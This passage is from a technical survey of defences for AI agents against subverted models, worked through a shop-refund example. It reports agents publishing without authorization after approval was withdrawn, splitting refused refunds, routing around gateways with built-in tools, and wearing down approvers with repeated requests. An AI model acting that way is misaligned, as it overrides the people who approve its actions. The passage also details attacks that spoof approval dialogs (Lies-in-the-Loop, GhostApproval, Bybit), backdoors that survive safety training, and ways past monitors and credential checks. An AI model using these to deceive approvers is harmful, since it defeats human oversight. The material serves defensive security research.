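The answer may depend on how the model was subverted. Training against injected text makes successful attacks rarer, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor with an unrelated trigger. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived later training that included safety examples. For a backdoored model, limits outside the model are more dependable protection than training.

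Those limits still leave many decisions to the model. The executor can make sure that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the lamp and goes back to the original card, but it can't determine whether the lamp arrived broken or the customer dropped it. A model that judges such cases well will save the shop money even if the executor doesn't rely on any of the model's claims.

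## What can a human approver rely on?

A shop that doesn't trust the model's judgment can send doubtful refunds to an employee. But the employee sees the request only on a screen, so the approval is only as reliable as what the screen shows. If a compromised component displays "$50 to the original card" when the request is for $480 to another card, an employee who approves the $50 refund actually authorizes the $480 one. Binding then protects the wrong action, because the digest belongs to the $480 request and the executor would refuse the $50 one.

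### The Bybit theft

In the largest known case, which did not involve AI, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, on 21 February 2025. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve a transaction. They reviewed transactions on a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which 11 governments monitor sanctions on North Korea, described the attack in October 2025. The attackers sent phishing emails to one of the supplier's developers, probably with malicious code disguised as a job test. This got them into the supplier's AWS account, where they altered the page's code. The altered page showed Bybit's signers a routine internal transfer, but the transaction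 they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

The altered code later became public. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how it worked:

1. The page checked whether it was handling Bybit's wallet. For other customers, it worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the page saved a copy of it and sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet software or device.
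3. After the signer had signed, the page put the original transfer back, next to a signature that belonged to the other transaction.
4. The next signer therefore presumably saw an ordinary transfer too.

The signatures were genuine and matched the transaction that took effect, so the wallet's own check accepted them.

The signers had one last chance to notice the swap, because their wallets received the real transaction. But even a wallet that displayed it would have shown long strings of code, and the most important difference was a field containing 1 instead of 0. In January, Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field. Some hardware wallets can't display such details, so their owners sign without seeing them.

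Rivas and colleagues suggest that a separate service checking each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft. Bybit normally used this wallet for simple transfers to another of its own wallets. A rule allowing only such transfers would have stopped the attack, though the January transaction would have needed an exception.

Something similar may have happened at WazirX, an Indian exchange that lost about $230 million in July 2024. According to the MSMT, investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three devices used for approval. Researchers suspect that the attackers manipulated the requests before the signers received them.

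### Lies-in-the-Loop

An attacker may not need to break into the approval page, because the AI agent supplies some of what the page shows. *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published by the security company Checkmarx in September 2025, describes an attack on Claude Code. The researchers planted instructions in a bug report and asked the agent to deal with the report. The agent then requested permission to run a command that contained the researchers' code, followed by so much harmless-looking text that the code scrolled off the top of the window.

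Every developer in the test approved the command. Checkmarx doesn't report how many there were, and notes that the attack doesn't work on every run.

In a follow-up, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, the researchers also put harmless text before the command, so a user who scrolled up to the beginning would still see nothing suspicious. They could also change the one-line summary in Claude Code's dialog. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, they found that planted formatting could change how the dialog looked only after the user had answered, so that flaw didn't mislead anyone.

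Neither vendor classed these findings as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that the user still has to give explicit permission and is responsible for reading the whole prompt, including the part that requires scrolling. Microsoft replied that its case required several unusual steps by the user, didn't reproduce reliably and came with warnings.

Anthropic's reply has some merit, because the dangerous command was in the dialog and a very careful reader could have found it. But a safeguard that depends on developers scrolling through a long block of text every time will not stop many attacks.

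### GhostApproval

Careful reading would not have helped against GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz disclosed in July 2026. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a malicious code project in which a file called "project_settings.json" is a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the user's computer, such as the list of keys accepted for login. When the agent follows the project's instructions to add a line to the settings file, it changes the sensitive file, which gives the attacker access to the computer.

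The researchers found versions of the problem in six coding agents:

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question about editing "project_settings.json" | Rejected the report, but newer versions show a warning |
| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's name | Fixed |
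| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the change | Acknowledged the report |
| Augment | No request for permission | Acknowledged the report |

Only the first three are failures of the display. In the other three, the agent changed the file before the user could approve anything.

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the real target, but the dialog didn't show it. Anthropic considered the case outside its threat model because the user had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz objects that such consent is meaningless if the dialog names the wrong file. That objection seems sound enough to merit a fix, since the user couldn't have discovered the mistake from the dialog.

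Anthropic later said it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. However, Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the first warning may not have covered this case.

### A screen drawn from the request

One remedy is to stop the agent from writing the description that the approver sees. In ASU, the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a gateway on a separate computer generates the approval card from the canonical request that the digest covers. The card lists every recipient, makes invisible characters visible and flags anyone the user has not dealt with before. The agent can still add an explanation, but it appears in a closed box labelled as untrusted.

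Two different requests must also never produce the same card. Kodathala and colleagues found that this can happen with the form a Model Context Protocol server can use to ask the user a question. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through after the user accepted.

The study tested the card with an email that an agent was supposed to send only to the user's boss, but to which it secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models, acting as approvers, all accepted the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Over a larger set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the study doesn't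 show how often an employee would notice an attack.

A subverted model can't falsify such a card, but it can propose a bad refund that the card displays correctly. The gateway could print the lamp's price next to the amount, but a program that can compare the two numbers can also refuse the refund without human approval. It is better to have the employee judge what can't be looked up in a database, such as whether the photo shows a broken lamp.

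The card is also less useful for code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" may name the command accurately, but the user learns almost nothing from it about what the script will do.

### A phone the agent can't operate

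An approval should also come from somewhere the agent can't reach. Kodathala and colleagues cite a security exercise in which two agents rightly distrusted an email that appeared to come from their owner. They then tried to verify it by messaging the owner's chat account, which might also have been compromised.

ASU uses a *passkey*, a secret key that stays on the user's phone. The gateway sends the card directly to the phone, the user approves it there, and the phone signs a value that includes the request's digest. The agent gets only an approval number. The shop has to register each employee's passkey securely, or an attacker could register one in the name of an employee who has none.

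The phone signs the value without displaying what it stands for, so the user depends on the web page that shows the card. If someone tampers with that page, the user is in the same position as Bybit's signers. A dedicated device that shows the action in plain words on its own display would be safer.

In the tests, the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the agent's own computer. It should have an advantage when an attacker controls that computer.

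A subverted model can't use the passkey, but it can keep sending approval requests until the user gives in. ASU limits the number of them, but repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

### A record of what the approver saw

When a refund is disputed, the shop needs to know whether the employee approved $480 or saw a false screen. ASU keeps the phone's signature as proof of which request the phone signed. Kodathala and colleagues found no comparable record in any of the ten agent frameworks and products they reviewed.

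The signature doesn't prove what was on the screen. To prove that, the shop would also have to keep the card, or the request and the exact version of the program that drew the card. The gateway should make this record, not the page. In the Bybit case, the page restored the original transfer after each signature, so a record taken from it would have shown nothing wrong.

If a subverted model proposed the refund, the record won't recover the money, but it can show that the employee saw the true amount, which directs investigators to the proposal.

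### How often do people just click yes?

These remedies all depend on the approver reading the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

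A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support its product decision to let a second model review commands by default. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

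The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a subverted agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In an earlier test, it approved 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions. Usually it had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. An employee's "fine, refund her" could be misread in the same way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

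### Fewer prompts or standing rules?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. A reviewer can read each of five requests, but after approving three hundred routine ones will probably approve a malicious one too. This is a reason to ask for approval only on a few important decisions. Claude Code's users seem to engage more with larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, some of the plan rejections may be requests for a better plan.

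An approver can instead set standing rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
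|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model handles some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person writes four standing rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in this study. But 18 actions are too few to test the fatigue that sets in after fifty prompts. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the groups may have differed.

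People also write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, which in practice allows almost anything.

The best arrangement for the shop is probably a narrow rule for routine refunds and an employee for the exceptions. The executor could pay automatically if the amount, the card and the daily total all pass its checks. A refund to a new card would go to an employee, who might then see three requests a day instead of forty. If the employee approves a whole plan, the executor still has to check each payment against it, because one careless approval could then cover many payments.

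A refusal needs to be as clear as an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. That is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if an employee refuses a $480 refund, the agent might propose two refunds of $240. The shop should therefore record the refusal against the order, not just that request.

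## What still has to be trusted, and what if it fails?

The designs so far shift trust from the model and the runtime to other components, usually a gateway, a policy engine and an executor. An obvious objection is that this only moves the problem, because an intruder who can take over the runtime might also take over the executor, and any component that checks the executor would need checking too.

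Some component always has to be trusted, and Ma and Schmid acknowledge that SecureClaw doesn't remove trust altogether. But the last component in the chain can be much easier to defend than a model. A model has to accept any text a customer might write, and nobody can list all the inputs that would make it misbehave. A refund executor doesn't interpret customers' messages, so they can't manipulate it. It accepts a request with a few fixed fields, compares some values, and pays or refuses. Its developers can make it reject malformed requests, test every rule, and leave the program unchanged for months.

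This argument covers the comparison, but not everything the comparison runs on. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate computer. The check is simple, but the program around it uses a web framework, two data stores and an image library, and a flaw in any of them might let an intruder in. Software libraries have been compromised before. Kodathala cites a case in which developers downloaded backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available.

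A small checker can also stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) report in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a verifier in their own system checked nothing for fifty days while its status page showed it as ready. The page showed it as ready because there were no errors, but a verifier that does nothing produces no errors. The shop could guard against this by sending its executor a one-cent refund request with an invalid approval every hour and raising an alarm if the refund goes through.

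### What the shop loses with each component

For each part of SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid list what the system can no longer guarantee if an attacker takes over that part. The last column applies their list to the refund.

| Compromised part | Guarantee lost | What could happen to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | None, because the design already treats it as hostile | It can stall the refund or propose a bad one, but can't change an approved one |
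| Gateway | Secrecy of protected data, and possibly the meaning of the digest | It can leak the customer's bank details, or attach the employee's confirmation of "$50" to a $480 request |
| Data store | Secrecy of protected data, and possibly the link between a reference ID and its value | CARD_7 can turn into an accomplice's card after the employee has approved it |
| Policy engine | Authorization of actions | It can allow a $5,000 refund, or one to a stranger |
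| Executor | Authorization of actions, completely, and possibly secrecy | It can pay any amount to any card that the payment key allows |

If the policy engine is compromised, the employee's confirmation may still stop a bad refund, but only if the executor has its own rule for when a refund needs confirmation. If the policy engine also decides when confirmation is needed, it can approve the refund without it. Nothing inside the shop can stop a compromised executor, so the executor deserves the most protection.

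A trusted part can also fail through an ordinary mistake. Ma and Schmid made their gateway overlook some sensitive fields at random. When it missed 1% of them, protected data leaked in 18 of 496 attack scenarios, and when it missed 20%, data leaked in 85. They advise operators to harden all four trusted parts, isolate their keys, keep logs and set up independent monitoring.

### A compromised model or a compromised control plane

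*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for agents that manage company infrastructure, distinguishes a compromised model from a compromised *control plane*, the services that set the policy, judge requests and issue permissions. A compromised model can request any action, but it gets only what the control plane allows. If the control plane itself is compromised, it issues genuine permissions for harmful actions, and these pass every later check.

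In the shop, a thief who gets into the policy administrator's account could attack without involving the model. The thief could raise the refund limit from $500 to $50,000. They could also add a signing key to the list that the executor accepts, and then write approvals at will.

A bad policy has the same effect even if nothing is stolen. In one of He and Yu's tests, a deliberately permissive policy let a scripted agent take a simulated protected server out of service. The permission was valid, and the system carried out the action as designed.

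If an agent can edit the policy, whoever controls the model also controls the control plane. aiAuthZ therefore keeps the policy in a database for which the agent has no credentials. The shop should apply the same rule to its other agents, because a coding agent that can release new versions of the policy engine has more power over refunds than the support agent does.

KedgeFlow's guarantees also assume that nobody can roll back the record of used permissions, which even a well-meaning administrator might do. Suppose the shop's list of used approvals is damaged on Tuesday and someone restores Sunday's backup. The list no longer shows that Monday's refunds were paid, so anyone with copies of their approvals can use them again until they expire. In He and Yu's design, any restoration must preserve the record of used permissions.

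KedgeFlow divides the work among nine roles, but several of them may run in one process. An intruder who takes over that process controls every role in it, so the number of roles is a poor measure of how many separate break-ins an attacker needs.

### Routes around the check

Complete mediation is probably the easiest condition to break in practice, because a single forgotten key is enough. He and Yu name several kinds of bypass, which could look like this in the shop:

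- *Direct API access.* The runtime can reach the payment company over the internet and has a key that works there.
- *Shell credentials.* The agent can run commands on a computer where an employee once logged in to the payment company's command-line program, which saved the login on disk.
- *Inherited tokens.* The program that starts the agent passes on its own settings, including a payment key that nobody meant the agent to have.
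- *Sub-agents.* The agent hands part of the job to another agent, which has its own key and doesn't use the gateway.

An agent can bypass a gateway without malice. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to an outside gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request to check.

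It is hard to confirm that no such route exists. He and Yu tried to contact their simulated service directly in three ways, and all three failed. But they note that these tests don't cover other clients that might be able to change the service. They also note that their test program had access to the real credential, so the result doesn't show that an agent couldn't have obtained it.

Companies may not know which agents they have. Oswal and Cadeddu note that anyone who can call a model's API can create one, and that the gateway cannot detect an agent that never contacts it. They have written and tested a tool that searches code for unregistered agents, but their running system does not use it yet.

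### Keeping the keys off the agent's machine

Kodathala offers three ways to close these routes, from weakest to strongest:

1. A small program scans the runtime's settings and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. It catches an honest oversight in a runtime it knows.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host computer's files. A built-in tool may still run, but it has nowhere to send a payment order.
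3. A *credential broker* on the gateway holds all the secrets. The agent writes a placeholder where the payment key belongs, and the broker fills in the real key only after the gateway has authorized the call.

With a broker, the agent can still contact the payment company from its own shell, but it has no key to present, so the shop doesn't have to anticipate which tool the agent will use.

The shop can close some routes it has forgotten about by having the payment company cancel the old key and giving the new one only to the executor. Every copy of the old key then stops working. This is more dependable than searching for the copies, but it doesn't help with a second account at the payment company or a browser still logged in to the payment company's website.

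The drawback is that the broker's machine now holds all the keys. With ten agents, an intruder there gets ten keys instead of the one they would get from the machine of an agent that held its own. Kodathala accepts that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design. The shop could reduce the damage by running a separate executor for each outside service, but it would then have more machines to maintain.

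### How far can attested hardware be trusted?

If the executor runs on a rented computer, the shop also depends on whoever operates that computer. Attested hardware, such as the enclave that the AEGIS relay runs in, is meant to reduce this dependence.

Even perfect hardware would not fix mistakes in the program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, stresses that attestation proves which code was loaded, not whether that code is correct. An executor that fails to compare currencies will still pass attestation.

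The hardware is also weaker than many users assumed. Server processors encrypt an enclave's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can place a device called an *interposer* between a memory module and its slot and watch for repeated values. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment.

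Researchers recorded the memory traffic while a fully updated Intel machine signed a single attestation, and worked out the secret key from that recording. With the key, they could sign a false statement that any given program was running in an enclave. They also ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check, and extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

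A related attack, Battering RAM, uses a device to make different memory addresses lead to the same physical location. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs under 50 euros.

Intel doesn't claim that its memory encryption protects against Battering RAM or WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind *TEE.fail*, and doesn't plan to list either in the CVE catalogue. Intel says an integrity mode on some newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would presumably do little against an attacker who only reads the traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the encryption itself.

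How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. If the shop rents a machine from a large cloud provider, an intruder on the internet can't plug anything into it, so the attack needs someone inside the data centre. But if a stranger runs an attested relay on their own computer, the enclave is supposed to keep out that stranger, who can open the case.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) demonstrates one on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with this form of protection. The attack uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the chip's security processor and extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD designed those keys so that old firmware can't compute the keys of newer firmware, but anyone with the original secret can compute them all. An operator who controls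 the host's software can therefore run vulnerable firmware and present it as fully updated.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That does little to help a customer who relies on attestation to rule out the old firmware. The shop can protect itself most simply by refusing attestations from that generation of chips.

To counter physical attacks, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes checking who manages the machine. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the customer checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate. A forged attestation from a computer outside the data centre fails because its processor has no certificate. The check adds about 5 milliseconds.

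This puts some trust back in the operator, which attested hardware was meant to avoid. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. The arrangement is still better than an ordinary server, because an administrator who can log in remotely but can't enter the machine hall has no access to the enclave.

### Dividing the approval between two parties

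The shop could also run two policy engines and have the executor pay only if both approve. With the invented figure of a 1% chance per year that an engine is compromised, the chance that both are is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%,

if the two are independent. But refunds stop whenever either engine is down. Requiring two approvals out of three avoids this, and the chance that at least two of the three engines are compromised is still only about 0.03%.

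Making the two engines independent is the difficult part. If one administrator can change both engines, and that administrator's account has a 0.2% chance of being stolen, the total risk is about 0.21%, almost all of it from the account. Requiring several signatures didn't protect Bybit, because all the signers relied on the same altered web page. Two engines with different suppliers, administrators and cloud accounts would be much better than two copies of the same one.

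Dividing authorization can also weaken it. Ma and Schmid describe an optional version of SecureClaw that is meant to keep customers' data from the policy evaluators. Two evaluators compute the decision together, without either learning the whole request. The design works only if they don't collude and both follow the protocol. A malicious evaluator can submit a wrong partial result with a valid authentication code, so the decision may be wrong even if the other evaluator is honest. With the figures above, the chance that at least one evaluator is compromised is about 2.0%, twice the risk with a single engine.

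Neither arrangement restrains a compromised executor. To do that, the payment company itself would have to require a second approval, as some business bank accounts do for large transfers. This is probably too slow for $50 refunds, but reasonable above a few thousand dollars.

### A record of what was executed

If a trusted part fails, the shop needs to find out. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a signed record that someone can check afterwards. A gateway signs each decision to allow or deny an action. The executor carries out the allowed actions, and a separate *recorder* signs an entry for each step. Every entry contains a digest of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the digest in the next one.

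A checking program then tests whether

- the work started under a valid permission that nobody had revoked,
- each action fell within what the gateway had allowed,
- denied requests led to no recorded effects,
- the chain of entries is intact, and
- the recorded software versions and inputs match, so that someone can replay the run.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the chance that an attacker can produce a record that passes even though something went wrong:

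P(bad run passes) ≤ δ + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

Here, δ is the negligible chance of breaking the signatures or digests. The other three terms are the chances that an effect never reached the record, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Cryptography doesn't make these three chances small, and the proof gives no values for them. The proof also assumes that the gateway's and recorder's signing keys are safe.

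The chance that an effect is missing from the record, ε_tc, depends on the same credential isolation as before. Only the executor may hold credentials that can change anything, and it must get the recorder's signed acknowledgment before each change. If a spare payment key exists outside the executor, a refund can go out without leaving an entry, and the other entries will still pass every test.

Rhodes and Kang tested the checker on 10,000 records for each kind of attack, and it rejected every record in which they had bypassed the gateway or altered the entries. They note that this result follows from how the checker works, so the trials confirm that the program runs correctly more than they measure security. The checker would still accept a harmful refund that the gateway had allowed.

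A compromised executor can also send the recorder a false report, for example by reporting a $50 refund and then paying $480. Even if the executor reports the correct amount, the entry doesn't prove the customer got the money, because the recorder signs it before the payment. The shop should therefore compare the record with the payment company's statement, which the executor can't edit.

It matters who can sign and store the record. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator of their system with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite and re-sign the whole history. Anyone with an earlier copy could prove the change, so the system lets customers export the records and check them without the supplier's systems. Kodathala similarly recommends regularly saving the latest digest to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

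An export can also be incomplete even if every entry in it is genuine. Oswal and Cadeddu found that their own software could report an export as complete when it had no way to check, so they changed it to report "not complete" in that case.

In a dispute, the type of signature matters too. In aiAuthZ, the gateway has a copy of each user's secret key, so it could forge a message from any of them. The shop may accept the gateway's log as proof, but an employee accused of requesting a fraudulent refund shouldn't. A passkey signature from the employee's phone, as in ASU, would be better evidence.

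Checking the record limits how long a theft can continue, although the record can't stop a payment. Suppose the payment company caps the executor's key at $1,000 a day, and the shop compares the record with the statement every morning. A thief who takes over the executor could steal $1,000 before midnight and another $1,000 before the morning check. The shop would then lose at most about $2,000, provided the executor can't raise its own limit and the statement shows payments without delay.

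## How well do these designs work in tests, and what do they cost?

In published tests, checks outside the model stop nearly every attack that researchers try. In most of the remaining failures, the policy allowed an action that reached the wrong person or object. With these checks, agents finish fewer harmless tasks, executors refuse some legitimate actions, and people have to write and maintain the rules. The added delay is usually minor.

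Many of the scores come from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an agent does everyday tasks such as handling email, paying bills and booking travel, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. Agent Security Bench (ASB) measures how often prompt injections make an agent take an action the attacker wants. In AgentLeak, several agents work together on private data, and the scorer looks for that data in their messages, shared memory and final answers.

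### SecureClaw's scores

Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on all three benchmarks and compared it with other defences. Faramesh checks each action against a policy but lets the agent read everything. Progent applies rules to the names and arguments of tool calls. CaMeL commits the agent to a plan before any model reads untrusted text.

| Measure | No defence | Faramesh | Progent | CaMeL | SecureClaw |
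|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks, of 629 | 198 | 144 | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack, of 629 | 297 | 300 | 337 | 195 | 356 |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack, of 97 | 68 | 59 | 59 | 29 | 59 |
| ASB: successful attacks, of 2,000 | 1,833 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| ASB: tasks completed under attack, of 2,000 | 17 | 74 | – | – | 1,778 |
| AgentLeak: attacked cases with a leak, of 496 | 466 | 466 | – | – | 16 |

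An agent that refuses everything would stop every attack, so attack counts mean little without task counts. Faramesh stopped all the ASB attacks but completed only 74 tasks. SecureClaw completed many more, partly because its executor follows a refusal with a fixed suggestion, such as saving a draft instead of sending it. In a sample of 50 ASB cases, these suggestions raised completed tasks from 35 to 43, and no attack succeeded with or without them.

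CaMeL was the only design that stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent. That comparison may be unfair to CaMeL because it needs its model to write the plan as a program, and all the runs in the table used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Ma and Schmid also had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to their test setup.

They later repeated the full ASB test with four other models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.7-Plus). Again no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 84% to 94% of the tasks. Without SecureClaw, attacks succeeded against three of these models in 50%, 65% and 85% of cases, so those three weren't already immune. They report no similar repeat of the AgentDojo test on newer models.

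### Switching off one protection at a time

SecureClaw's two main protections are the executor's check on actions and the reference IDs that stand in for private data. Ma and Schmid switched each one off in 24 attacked AgentLeak cases.

| Protections on | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Reference IDs only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
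| Executor's check only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Neither | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The reference IDs therefore prevented the leaks, while the executor's check had no clear effect on leaks. The check protects actions. In the payment test mentioned earlier, it stopped all four unauthorized payments and let the legitimate one through.

The benchmarks mostly test a model that has read something malicious. To test a hostile runtime, Ma and Schmid sent 29 requests directly to the executor. Twenty-five were attacks, with changed recipients, forged, expired or already used approvals, and approvals from another session. The executor refused all 25 and accepted the four valid requests. This test is the closest match to the threat model considered here, but the system's designers chose the attacks, so they may have left out ones they also failed to consider when they built the system.

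The scores provide almost no evidence about human approval. No action needed a person's confirmation in the main ASB run or in four repeat runs of AgentDojo. The AgentLeak runs required confirmation before releasing the final answer, but a program gave it automatically.

### Refusing actions whose approval has lapsed

Santos-Grueiro repeated the LangChain test described earlier with one check before the tool ran and another in the ticket service. The system refused all 28 unauthorized ticket changes. Four of the five models then reread the ticket in every run. They made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

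In a second test, agents built on OpenHands did a longer job. They fixed old bugs in a widely used Python library, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval, the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live version. In that case, the instructions allowed the agent to publish to a separate test version.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did four runs per condition. Without a check on the approval, the agents published without authorization in all 12 runs where approval had been withdrawn. With the check, they never did, and all 12 runs with a valid approval still succeeded. After a refusal, the agents published to the test version 11 times and stopped once.

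The code in the 12 unauthorized publications passed its tests, so a score based only on working code would have counted them as successes. The two weaker models, Qwen and Gemma, published anything in only 2 of 32 runs, so their results provide little evidence about the check.

### Is a rule in the prompt enough?

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared telling an agent which tools it may use with running a proxy that removes forbidden tools from the list the model receives. The test had 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asks an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

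| Model | No rule | List of allowed tools in the prompt | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

A later paper, *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), describes Uppala's range of 48.5% to 68.5% as the result of "prompt-only control", but the models in that condition had no instructions about which tools to avoid. The only prompt rule Uppala tested was the explicit list, which let through 4% to 37%.

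The setup also made the models look worse because they couldn't decline to choose a tool, and none of the three is a current leading model. Still, an instruction that fails even 4% of the time is a poor way to guard a payment tool when an attacker can keep trying.

Removing forbidden tools from a model's list doesn't protect the data that a permitted tool returns. In tests by Lee and Lee, models leaked protected values in 56 of 219 attacks when the prompt forbade it, and in 54 of 219 when a filter had removed the forbidden tools.

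### How to read a zero

The proxy's 0% was certain in advance, since a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list, and the proxy also refuses calls to unlisted tools. Many of the zeros in this field have a similar explanation. Let *A* be the set of actions that the executor allows and *U* the set of actions that the scorer counts as violations. The test then counts actions in

*A* ∩ *U*,

meaning those that are in both sets. If the scorer uses the executor's own rule, *U* contains exactly the actions outside *A*. The overlap is empty, and the score is zero for every model and every attack.

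Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this about the protected runs in the main study of service tasks. Such a zero is still useful because a wiring mistake, like a forgotten route around the executor, would have produced a higher number. The same runs also show whether agents can still do their jobs, but they can't show that the rule is right. If the shop's rule allows refunds up to $500 and the scorer uses the same rule, a $480 refund to a thief counts as a success.

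None of the 2,000 ASB attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and this result is more informative because the benchmark has its own scorer. If those attacks were a random sample of some larger set, the success rate across that set would probably be below about 0.2%. That estimate wouldn't apply to a cleverer attacker, who would use attacks from outside the set.

A count of zero can also leave out actions that never reached the check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) ran the same 15 actions under several arrangements of controls and recorded what happened with a sensor in the operating system's kernel (its core). One arrangement combined a gateway with the agent program's own permission system. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and connecting directly to the network, took effect without a check. A test of the tool calls alone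 would have found complete coverage.

ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, did nearly the opposite. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message but checked the other seven actions. By these counts, the two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't test them together.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that evaluations also check which unauthorized effects remain possible, even if no agent caused them during the test.

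### The failures that remained

All four successful AgentDojo attacks on SecureClaw used actions that the policy allowed. In three, the policy didn't tie the action closely enough to the right person or context. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted kind of change to the wrong object. The executor enforced the policy correctly, but the rules were too coarse.

Of the 16 AgentLeak cases with a leak, 15 had it in the final answer and one in a message between agents. The model also receives some information by design, in the short summaries that accompany the reference IDs. Ma and Schmid compared the summaries for 122 pairs of records that differed in one secret detail. In 35 pairs, the summaries also differed, so a model could have told the two records apart.

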